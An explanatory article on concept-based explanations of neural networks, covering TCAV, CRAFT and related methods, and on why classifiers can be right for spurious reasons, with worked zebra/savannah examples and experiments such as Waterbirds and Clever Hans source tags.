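# Concept-based explanations of neural networks, and correct predictions that rest on spurious concepts

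## What is a concept-based explanation?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's prediction in terms of ideas that a person can name and recognise in many inputs, such as stripes in photographs or femininity in biographies. It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make trained models' behaviour understandable to people. Earlier explanations in that field mostly scored an input's pixels or words. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) contributed greatly to the shift to concepts by measuring how far a network's prediction of "zebra" depends on stripes.

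People are interested in concept-based explanations partly because a network can make correct predictions for a poor reason. Most photographs of zebras also show grassland, so a network trained on them can label a photograph "zebra" partly or wholly because of the grass. Its accuracy on similar photographs will still be very high, so someone who wants to know whether the animal or the background produced the label has to examine how the network reached it.

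### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For networks trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection used in many experiments in this field, the list has 1,000 labels, including "zebra" and "chain saw". A neural network processes an input in steps called layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the pixel values, and each later layer computes a new list from the previous layer's list. The list that a layer computes for one input is that layer's activations. The final layer produces one number for each label, the class score, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

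Most concept methods split the network at one layer. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) represents the model as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input x into activations and g turns the activations into class scores. People can't interpret h(x) directly because in ResNet50, a widely used image network, it can contain hundreds of thousands of unlabelled numbers.

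In the same framework, a concept is a function that gives every possible input a value between 0 and 1. For the concept "savannah", a photograph full of dry grass gets a 1, a kitchen gets a 0, and a strip of grass behind a fence gets something in between. In practice, people rarely write such a function down. Kim and colleagues define a concept by a set of example images, and 30 pictures from a search engine were enough for some of their tests. The examples don't have to come from the network's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its labels.

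### Heat maps and concepts

The usual alternative to a concept-based explanation is feature attribution, which scores each pixel or word by its importance to the prediction. A simple version computes the derivative of the network's "zebra" score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. For a photograph, the results form a heat map that might be bright over the zebra's flank and dark over the grass.

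A heat map of a zebra photograph can usefully show whether a model relied on the animal's flank or, more worryingly, on the grass. But stripes, black-and-white colouring and a horse-like outline all occupy the same patch of flank, so the map can't show which of them mattered. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the difference between "where" a model looks and "what" it sees there. Its example is a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet50 labelled "shovel". A conventional heat map marked some regions but didn't explain the mistake. The CRAFT method found two influential patterns in the activations, which the researchers identified as dirt and ski pants. Photographs of shovels often show people in ski pants clearing snow, which suggests a reason for the error. The researchers chose these names by looking at image crops in which each pattern is strong,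 and someone else might have chosen "padded white fabric" instead of "ski pants".

To explain the zebra predictions of an Inception network trained on ImageNet, *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) used six concepts: animal, striped, savannah, four-legged, horse shape and colour. Each concept came from about 100 images that show it and about 100 that do not. For savannah, these were images of grassy backgrounds and images of other natural and man-made scenes. The network seemed to depend mostly on the presence of an animal and on stripes. Grassy backgrounds also pushed the prediction towards "zebra", while four legs had a small effect and colour had almost none. A heat map could have shown that some background pixels mattered in a single photograph, but not that the relevant concept was savannah or how its influence compared with that of stripes.

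Kim and colleagues tested whether people misread heat maps, using photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that carried a written caption, such as the word "cab" along the bottom. They trained four networks on versions of the data in which the caption matched the picture more or less often, then removed the captions and checked how well each network performed. This showed approximately whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to each network. Fifty online workers looked at heat maps for two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. Their ratings identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

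The workers saw only two kinds of heat map, so the result shows a weakness in those maps but does not show that concepts do better. Fel and colleagues compared concepts with heat maps more directly. They asked people to learn a model's behavior from explanations and then predict its output on new images. People predicted significantly better with CRAFT than with the heat-map methods in two of three scenarios.

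### One prediction or a whole class

A local explanation concerns the prediction for a single input. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) adds that such an explanation describes the model only in the neighbourhood of that input. A global explanation concerns the model's general behaviour, for instance over all photographs of zebras.

A heat map explains a single image. Its scores can't usefully be averaged over a class, because the pixel in the top left corner may be sky in one photograph and an ear in the next. A concept such as stripes keeps its meaning across photographs, so its scores can be added up over a class and compared between a single image and its class. Schrouff and colleagues show this with three zebra photographs taken at different distances. As the animal fills more of the frame, the score for stripes rises and the score for "horse" falls, roughly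 as one would hope. They state that they chose the three photographs by hand.

Their user study suggests that the distinction matters when explaining a particular prediction. Seventy-eight machine learning researchers and practitioners guessed whether the network would output "zebra" for each of 40 images. Those without any explanation were right 69% of the time. Those with only the global explanation were right 65% of the time, so it did not help and may have hurt. Those with both the global explanation and a local one for each image were right 82% of the time. The gain came mainly on images that the network labelled correctly and on images whose proper label the participants disputed. On the 11 images that the network got wrong, accuracy went from 68% to 74%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Some participants also wondered whether the six concepts covered everything that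 mattered. If a network responded to something outside those six, such as a photographer's watermark, the chart would not have shown it.

### Where the concepts come from

That worry leads to a choice every method has to make. Either people choose the concepts in advance, or an algorithm finds them in the network. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) calls the two approaches supervised and unsupervised, and points to the cost of choosing by hand: it takes time, and the resulting list may be incomplete. An algorithm avoids that particular blind spot but hands back patterns without names, and somebody then has to decide whether a pattern is "ski pants". A separate choice is whether to explain a finished network or to build concepts into a new one. The main families of method are these:

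- Concept testing takes a finished network and a person's examples of a concept and measures how the class score responds to that concept, as in TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues.
- Concept discovery searches a finished network's activations for recurring patterns, with tools such as CRAFT or sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary).
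- Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts and then predict the label from them.
- Input-editing methods hide or alter the concept in the photograph or text and compare the network's outputs before and after.

### Four questions about the savannah

Suppose a network has correctly labelled a photograph of a zebra standing on the savannah. People who ask whether the network "has" or "knows about" the savannah may have any of four questions in mind:

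1. Does the photograph show savannah?
2. Do the network's activations encode savannah?
3. Does the prediction use savannah?
4. Should the prediction use savannah?

Anyone can tell whether the photograph shows savannah by looking at it. The network encodes savannah if a simple classifier that receives only the network's activations can sort savannah photographs from others. Networks usually encode the concepts that a photograph shows and not others, but the astronaut is an exception. He was not wearing ski pants, yet on Fel and colleagues' reading the network's activations contained the pattern for them.

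A network can encode a concept in its activations without using it to make predictions, and confusing the two is an easy and harmful mistake. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and colour had no connection with the answer. The network learned the task perfectly, yet its activations still separated red bars from green. Similarly, the savannah in a photograph leaves traces in the activations simply because it is part of the input.

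Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, inserted the image of a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions. They trained one network on data where 40% of the melanoma images contained the lens, and it learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma. They trained another on data without the lens, then tested both on the same images, with the lens in 10% of the melanoma cases. To judge how strongly a layer encoded a concept, they used their own measure, the share of the layer's variation that the concept accounts for. By this measure, the early layers of both networks encoded the lens. Its share faded from about four layers before the output in the network trained without the lens, but stayed large all the way to the class scores in the other. Finding the lens encoded in an early layer therefore doesn't show that a network treats it as a sign of melanoma.

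A prediction uses a concept if changing the concept would change the model's output, meaning the class score. For example, if removing the grass from an image lowers the "zebra" score from 0.98 to 0.80, the grass contributed to the prediction even though the label is still "zebra". A concept-based explanation has to identify the concepts a prediction uses, because explaining a prediction means making a claim about what produced it. The explanation is faithful to the extent that this claim matches what the model computes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, warns that an explanation can look correct while citing a concept that is neither necessary nor sufficient for the output. An explanation that cites grass would have this flaw if removing the grass left the "zebra" score unchanged and grass alone could not produce that score.

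Several methods distinguish how a network encodes a concept from how it uses that concept to make a prediction. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues compute one number for how strongly a concept appears in the activations of an image region and another for how much it adds to or subtracts from the class score. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) looks for two directions in the activations, one that locates the concept in the image and one that shows how the prediction changes when the concept varies.

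The blunter approach is to change the photograph itself. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas and Nair (2026) use a model trained on both images and text to find pictures that contain a concept, locate it in each picture, cover it up and record how the output changes. This needs no access to the network's activations. However, as Grobrügge and colleagues discuss, the colour used to cover the concept is seldom neutral, and the network may react to the patch as well as to the missing grass.

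Whether the prediction should use savannah depends on what the classifier is for, so measuring the network cannot settle it. On a reserve where few other animals live, savannah is fair evidence of a zebra. In a system that must also recognise zebras in zoos and lorries, it is a spurious concept, one that occurs with the label in the training data but should not decide the prediction. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron" in a standard image network. This score had the same form as the score for stripes and zebras, so people had to judge that the first was a bias and the second common sense.

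### The same questions for a biography

The same four questions apply to text classifiers, where the stakes are higher. For example, a network that predicts occupations might be given this invented biography: "He operates on patients with heart disease and teaches at the university hospital." The network labels it "surgeon", which is correct. It may have relied on the phrase "operates on patients", or on "he" if most surgeons in its training data were men.

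A word-level heat map would score "he" and "operates" separately. A concept covers more than individual words, since a text can convey gender through a first name, a mention of "his wife" or a women's college, and can convey surgery without the word "operates". The biography plainly indicates a man, and an employer screening candidates would say that his gender should not affect the label. It is harder to tell whether the model encodes gender and whether it uses gender to predict the label.

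Here too, finding the concept in a network's activations is little evidence that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. A second classifier could still read the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations with 78% to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. It did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information about tense came from the word embeddings, the ready-made lists of numbers that represented each word. When the networks started from random embeddings instead, accuracy dropped to between 60% and 63%. These were small models by later standards, but an occupation classifier built on pretrained language components can inherit information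 about gender in the same way, whether or not it uses that information.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore examined what influences a text model's behaviour, rather than what one can extract from the model. For the surgeon, the most direct check is to replace "he" with "she", leave every other word unchanged, and compare the two scores for "surgeon". The two biographies form a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ in one concept and are otherwise as alike as possible. Changing the pronoun isolates the concept far better than painting out a savannah, at least in a sentence where the pronoun is the only sign of gender.

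## Why can a correct prediction rest on the wrong concept?

Training adjusts a network to give right answers, regardless of how it reaches them. For each training photograph, the network computes a score for each class, and a formula called the loss turns these scores into a penalty, which is small when the correct label scores much higher than the others. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, many thousands of times to lower the average penalty. If one network outputs "zebra" because of the stripes and another produces the same scores because of the grass, both get the same penalty.

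The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) separates the "what" of a problem, the task of getting from image to label, from the "how", the cues a model bases its answer on. A cue is anything in the input that helps to predict the label, whether or not people have a name for it. Ordinary training specifies only the "what", so it does not stop a network from relying entirely on spurious cues.

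### Two rules for telling zebras from horses

Take an invented example. Someone trains a network on 1,000 photographs of zebras and 1,000 of horses. Of the zebras, 950 stand on savannah and 50 stand elsewhere, in zoos and paddocks. Of the horses, 950 stand elsewhere and 50 on savannah. The network might learn either of two simple rules:

- The background rule outputs "zebra" for savannah and "horse" for any other background. It labels 950 zebras and 950 horses correctly, which is 1,900 photographs out of 2,000, or 95%.
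- The stripes rule outputs "zebra" when it detects stripes and "horse" when it doesn't. It misses some distant zebras and sometimes mistakes the shadow of a fence for stripes. If it errs on 7% of each class, it labels 930 zebras and 930 horses correctly, or 93%.

Training on these photographs can therefore favour the background. If the stripes rule errs equally often on every background, even a rule that used both cues would follow the background whenever they disagreed. For example, the photographs that show savannah but no detectable stripes would include about 67 zebras (7% of 950) and 47 horses (93% of 50), so "zebra" would still be the better guess. Real networks produce graded scores, so they would probably use both cues to some extent and be less confident when the two conflict.

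Now suppose that half of each class stands on savannah. The background rule labels 500 zebras and 500 horses correctly, so its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing. The stripes rule's accuracy stays at 93%.

Developers normally check a network on a test set of photographs held back from training. They often create it by splitting one collection at random, so about 95% of the test zebras also stand on savannah. On that test set, the background rule scores about 95% and the stripes rule about 93%, so the background rule looks slightly better even though it will fail elsewhere. Collecting more test photographs from the same source would only make those two figures more precise.

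You also can't tell which rule the network uses from one correct prediction if the photograph shows both stripes and savannah, because both rules output "zebra". The table gives each rule's output for the four possible combinations of stripes and savannah, assuming any stripes are clear enough to detect.

| Photograph | Background rule | Stripes rule | Number in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and savannah | zebra | zebra | 950 |
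| Stripes, no savannah | horse | zebra | 50 |
| Savannah, no stripes | zebra | horse | 50 |
| Neither | horse | horse | 950 |

Only photographs of zebras away from the savannah and horses on it distinguish the two rules. On those 100 photographs, the background rule gets every label wrong and the stripes rule gets about 93 right. A developer who scored these photographs separately would notice the background rule's errors immediately, but would first have to suspect the background and sort the photographs by it. Real zebra classifiers can mix the two rules, as the one Schrouff and colleagues examined seemed to do.

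### Why networks favour some cues

In the example, the background was slightly more reliable than the stripes. Networks can also rely on the less reliable of two cues. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by distinguishing a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

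One experiment used artificial data to test whether networks prefer a cue that is more available in the input over one that predicts the label better. Each input mixed two hidden numbers. The sign of one, the core cue, matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the other, the shortcut, matched it less often. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. Because the two cues were correlated, even the statistically best classifier relied on the shortcut to some degree, so they compared each trained network with that classifier. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core cue, even though the shortcut was wrong more often. This bias grew with the number of layers and was small in linear models, which only add up weighted inputs.

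They also derived the trade-off between predictivity and availability for a very wide network with one hidden layer, using several approximations. Such a network depends more on whichever cue has the larger product a × μ, where a is the cue's availability and μ rises with its predictivity. μ is about 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and about 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the network depends more on the less predictive cue once that cue is more than about 1.24 times as available as the other.

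In photographs, size seems to be an important part of availability. Hermann and colleagues generated images that each contained a circle and a square, and used the colour of each shape as a cue. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable cue. A background usually covers more pixels than the animal in front of it, which would tend to make savannah more available than stripes. Availability also depends partly on predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises as its correlation with the true label rises.

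Once a network has learned one sufficient cue, training does little to teach it another. With two labels and the usual loss, cross-entropy, the size of the correction from one photograph is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds the other's. This is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5, which is about 75 times smaller. If a network learns savannah early, the 950 zebras on savannah soon have large margins, so their photographs hardly affect the weights any more, even though they also show stripes.

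*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation (the gradient is the list of corrections to the weights) and analysed how it depends on a feature's frequency. In its simplified setting, every example of a class contains one feature, and a fraction λ of them also contain a second. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so both are perfectly reliable. Training stops when the network assigns a probability of at least 1 − δ to the right label for every example. The probability it then assigns to the right label when only the rarer feature is present is at most 1/(1 + e^(−λ log((1 − δ)/δ))). If the rarer feature occurs in a tenth of the class's examples and training continues to 99.99% confidence, that probability is at most about 72%, where 50% would mean that the network had learned nothing about the feature.

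In an experiment from the same work, researchers brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture, then trained a network on the result. It labelled all of the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the original ones, which is worse than random guessing. Whiskers and muzzles were still visible in the training pictures, but the network could reach a perfect score using brightness alone. In the zebra example, nearly every zebra photograph shows stripes, so their frequency would make the network more likely to learn them. Any advantage the savannah had would have to come from its size or simplicity.

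*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the analysis to features of different strengths. Its main theorem shows that in a simplified network with two features whose learning is linked, making the stronger feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In a demonstration, a network had to separate two curved groups of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used almost only their horizontal position. Longer training and several standard remedies for overfitting didn't change this. The paper also notes that ignoring weaker features can protect a network from learning noise if the dominant feature is equally reliable on new data.

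The 100 unusual photographs in the zebra example would still produce large corrections, since the background gives the wrong answer for them. These corrections don't necessarily make the network learn stripes, because a large network can fit a few exceptions without learning a rule that works on new ones.

### Experiments with birds, backgrounds and a copyright tag

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed this with Waterbirds, a dataset built much like the zebra example. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, appeared against an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds against a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. In the test set, half of each class appeared on each kind of background, so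 the rare combinations had enough images to measure.

A ResNet50 trained in the standard way labelled every training image correctly, including those 56. Its test accuracy was 97.3% when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted as in the training data, but only 60.0% on the worst combination. Stopping the training early widened the gap, with a weighted average of 93.8% and only 6.7% on the worst combination. Minimising the loss on the worst combination, rather than the average loss, raised that 6.7% to 86.0%. This method requires someone to label the background of every training image, so it helps only against cues that people already suspect.

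Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. In a standard dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, contradictions often contain "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". When the examples were grouped by label and by whether they contained one of these words, a language model with an average accuracy of 82.5% scored 65.7% on its worst group.

Hermann and colleagues also used Waterbirds to test whether a network relies on the background more than the statistics justify. They kept the bird 99% reliable as a cue and varied how reliable the background was. As the background became more reliable, a ResNet-18's accuracy on mismatched birds fell much faster than the best possible classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour recovered some of the loss, which supports their account of availability. Researchers still use the dataset, though it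 has flaws. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also evaluates on a version with corrected labels, and reports that most existing training remedies lose accuracy on the worst group when the mix of species in the rare groups changes.

The researchers who built Waterbirds chose the 95% match between bird and background. In ordinary image collections, the link between object and background depends on where animals live and what people photograph. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (*Noise or Signal*, 2020) measured the effect of this link in ImageNet. They sorted images into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone labelled around 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

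That result shows that backgrounds contain useful information, but not that a normally trained network uses it. Xiao and colleagues therefore pasted each object onto a background from another image of its own class, and separately onto one from a random class. Both versions had the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them isolated the effect of a matching background. Networks trained on the whole of ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with the random backgrounds; ResNet50 fell from 82.3% to 76.3%. Networks trained only on the nine classes lost 13 to 22 points. The researchers also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network output the background's class instead of the object's. This figure describes the worst case, and the results with random backgrounds better indicate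 how much ordinary mismatches matter.

Pasted images can look odd, so it also helps to test networks on photographs of real animals in unfamiliar places. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-labelling service three photographs of cows. Its top five labels included "cow" for the animals in a pasture, but not for those by the sea. Three chosen photographs can't measure the problem, so the researchers also used images from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. They trained a network on images from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it on 15 kinds of animal. It misclassified 19% of new images from the same locations and 41% of images from nine other locations.

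The background explains only part of that gap, because lighting and camera type also differ between locations. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animals, the error rate fell a lot at both sets of locations, but it was still 20% at the new ones, compared with 8% at the locations used in training.

A spurious cue can also be something people wouldn't normally think of as context. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small tag naming their source. One model, an older type of classifier that isn't a deep network, relied mainly on this tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the model's prediction considerably, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari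 changed its output from "car" to "horse". The images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the dataset's competition had overlooked the tags for years.

The other model was a deep network, and removing the tag barely changed its output for horses. Both models had high test accuracy for horses, so their accuracy did not reveal this difference. But the deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the developers had added to make the images square. This padding was mostly plain blue in the aeroplane images. Researchers call models that rely on such cues "Clever Hans" predictors. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioners' facial expressions.

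### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to be more robust to changed backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 image models, including CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had erased the original object. They ranked how well each pasted object fit its background by how similarly ten image classifiers represent its class and the erased object's class. Accuracy trended downward in all 35 models as the fit worsened, falling by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-fitting to the worst-fitting backgrounds. Replacing the surroundings with plain black, white or noise lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs. When six of the models saw a background alone, they still picked the erased object's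 label 13.3% of the time from 1,000 possible labels.

These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which came from nine broad classes. Accuracy declined steadily when the measure of how well an object fit its background used distances between classes from image classifiers, but distances based on word meanings gave different curves. For a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with human surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less fitting.

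Bersch and colleagues also examined one of the models, which processes an image in small patches. In some of its errors, many patches still indicated the correct object while the final prediction did not, so the model had encoded the object without using that information properly. A simple re-ranking based on the patches improved accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they had analysed. But most of the accuracy lost to mismatched backgrounds came from errors in which few patches indicated the object.

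Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, were trained on far more varied pictures, but they make similar mistakes. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o and then human reviewers to pick out errors that seemed to come from a spurious cue. For example, a model might answer that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, even in bright sunshine. For each case, they generated one set of images with the cue and one without. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower with the cue present.

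The best of 15 models answered 37.9% of the original 124 questions correctly, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The 37.9% score exaggerates the models' weakness because the researchers had deliberately collected questions that another model got wrong. On the generated images with the cue present, the best model reached 51%, still far below its 82% on ordinary questions. These scores may not apply to the stronger models released since. However, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still warns that vision-language models may rely on the background even when the object is missing, and so report things that the image doesn't contain.

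Yang and colleagues reduced the errors in two ways. Warning GPT-4o in the prompt about spurious cues raised its accuracy on the 124 questions from 16% to 42%. Further training a smaller model on images with misleading cues raised its accuracy from 35% to 78% on kinds of cue it had not trained on. However, the smaller model's overall performance on ordinary questions dropped by 14%, which suggests that the same shortcuts had been helping it there.

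### When context is fair evidence

Context can help identify an object. Human vision uses it too, as Xiao and colleagues note, and the grass around a blurred animal at dusk may be among the best evidence of what the animal is. But a network labelled about 35% of their test images correctly in the original and wrongly when the object was placed on a random background. A network trained on random backgrounds was much less affected by background changes, but less accurate on unaltered photographs. Yang and colleagues accordingly describe the cues in their collection as not necessarily irrelevant, but not reliable in general.

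In the invented example, the background rule is more accurate than the stripes rule only while more than 93% of each class appears against its usual background. A copyright tag is a worse cue because it is linked to horses only in one collection of pictures. People may also rule out a cue that stays reliable, such as gender in predicting occupations.

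## How is a concept that people have chosen tested in a trained network?

Testing whether a zebra classifier relies on the background does not require retraining the network. Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), requires access to the network's activations, pictures that show the concept and random pictures. It gives a score between 0 and 1 for each combination of concept, class and layer, such as stripes, "zebra" and the last layer before the output.

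### From example pictures to a direction

The user first collects pictures of the concept and a set of random pictures. For stripes, the concept pictures might show striped shirts, awnings and wallpaper. The user runs both sets through the network and records each picture's activations at a chosen layer. If the layer computes m numbers, each picture becomes a point in m-dimensional space.

Next, the user trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. This classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers "striped" if the total is above zero. Its boundary is the set of points where

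v · a + b = 0

a is the list of activations, v is the list of weights and b is the constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. The weights v form an arrow, called the normal, that is at right angles to the boundary and points towards the striped pictures. Scaled to a length of 1, this arrow is the concept activation vector (CAV).

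The classifier's accuracy on new pictures indicates how well the layer encodes the concept. Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy on a separate test set one third the size of the training set. Colours were easy to classify at every layer, while people and objects became easier in later layers.

The example pictures limit how good a CAV can be. To check their CAVs, Kim and colleagues sorted photographs by how closely their activations pointed in the direction of a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because many of the CEO pictures showed suits. Users can make a CAV more specific by replacing the random pictures with pictures of related concepts, such as dots and meshes for a CAV of stripes. The researchers call this a relative CAV and used it in many of their experiments.

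### From a direction to a score

The next step measures how the class score responds when the activations move slightly along the CAV. As before, h(x) stands for the activations of input x, and gₖ for the part of the network that turns activations into the score for class k. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [gₖ(h(x) + εv) − gₖ(h(x))] / ε = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

The gradient ∇gₖ gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. Its dot product with the CAV is the directional derivative S(x), the rate at which the score changes in the direction of the concept. If S(x) is positive for a zebra photograph, a small step towards "striped" raises the "zebra" score. The step changes only the activations, so nobody has to edit the photograph.

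The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of inputs in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in class k)

Take an invented layer with only two activations, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and four zebra photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 | 2.0 | yes |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 | −0.2 | no |
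| C | (−1, 1) | −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.2 | yes |
| D | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 1.0 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photographs A and C count equally, although the "zebra" score responds ten times as strongly in A. If all four sensitivities were 0.001, the TCAV score would rise to 1, even though stripes would hardly affect the prediction.

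Sensitivities have no fixed scale, so a value of 2.0 may be large in one network and small in another. Counting their signs gives a share between 0 and 1, which is easier to read and compare. Kim and colleagues noted that a different measure could take the size of the sensitivities into account.

A score near 1 means moving towards the concept raises the class score for nearly all inputs, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

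### Ruling out chance

A linear classifier will produce a CAV from any two sets of pictures, including two random sets. That CAV means nothing, but it still has a TCAV score, which could be high by accident. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend training the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with different random pictures. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5:

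t = (average score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. If t is far enough from zero, chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. The usual threshold for significance is also halved to allow for testing more than one hypothesis.

The code that Kim and colleagues published uses a slightly different test, which compares the concept's scores with scores from CAVs made entirely from random pictures, according to Schrouff and colleagues, who consulted them about it. Kim and colleagues also described this version in their conference slides. It has the advantage of showing what scores meaningless directions get at the same layer of the same network.

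The test can remove misleading results. At one layer of an image network, CAVs for dots scored high for "zebra" but failed the test. The textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* gives a smaller example, with 50 pictures in each set and ten random sets. Stripes and zigzags passed the test for "zebra", and dots again failed.

A statistically significant score isn't necessarily a large one. Suppose 500 runs give an average score of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then t is about 3.4, which is significant, although the concept raises the class score for barely more than half of the inputs. Even an average score of 1 would show only that the concept raises the class score for every input, not that it raises it by much.

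### What the original experiments found

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Some results were as expected. Red mattered for "fire engine", Siberian huskies mattered for "dogsled", and stripes mattered for "zebra", with a score of about 0.9 in their slides. The influence of stripes appeared in fairly early layers.

Other results pointed to spurious concepts. TCAV rated arms as more important for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. Researchers had already found that images generated to strongly activate the network's "dumbbell" output showed an arm holding the weight, and TCAV quantified that association. It also linked "ping-pong ball" to a racial concept, more strongly in layers near the output, although neither network had race among its labels.

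These findings are plausible, but nobody knew what the two networks actually relied on. The closest test to one with a known answer used the captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers described earlier. The four networks were trained on data with different noise levels, where the noise level is the chance that a random word had replaced the correct caption. The researchers made separate CAVs for the pictures and the captions, and for the caption CAVs they shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

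"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" used accuracy on photographs without captions as an approximate measure of how much each network relied on the picture rather than the caption. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks, so they must have learned to recognise cabs from the picture, even when the training captions were perfectly reliable. The TCAV score for the picture was also high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose with the noise level in the training captions.

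This supports TCAV, but the known answer is only approximate. A network that does well without captions can classify an image from the picture alone, but it might still rely on the caption when there is one. The test also covered only a few classes, and the two concepts were easy to tell apart.

The same networks were used in the comparison with heat maps, where online workers identified the more important concept only 52% of the time. For cabs, workers who saw heat maps from the network trained with perfect captions wrongly thought that the caption mattered more. For the network trained with random captions, workers saw no clear difference between the two concepts. Whenever one of the two kinds of heat map conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

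The medical case concerned diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A network graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe), and Kim and colleagues reported an accuracy of 85%. They made CAVs for signs that doctors use to diagnose the disease. For level 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors associate with that level and low for a sign that they do not.

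For level 1, the network seemed to depart from medical practice, because a type of aneurysm that is more common at level 2 had a fairly high score. This fitted a known error, as the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor advising the researchers said she would like to reduce the weight the model gave this sign at level 1. TCAV had suggested a possible cause of the error, but Kim and colleagues did not report changing the network to see whether the error went away.

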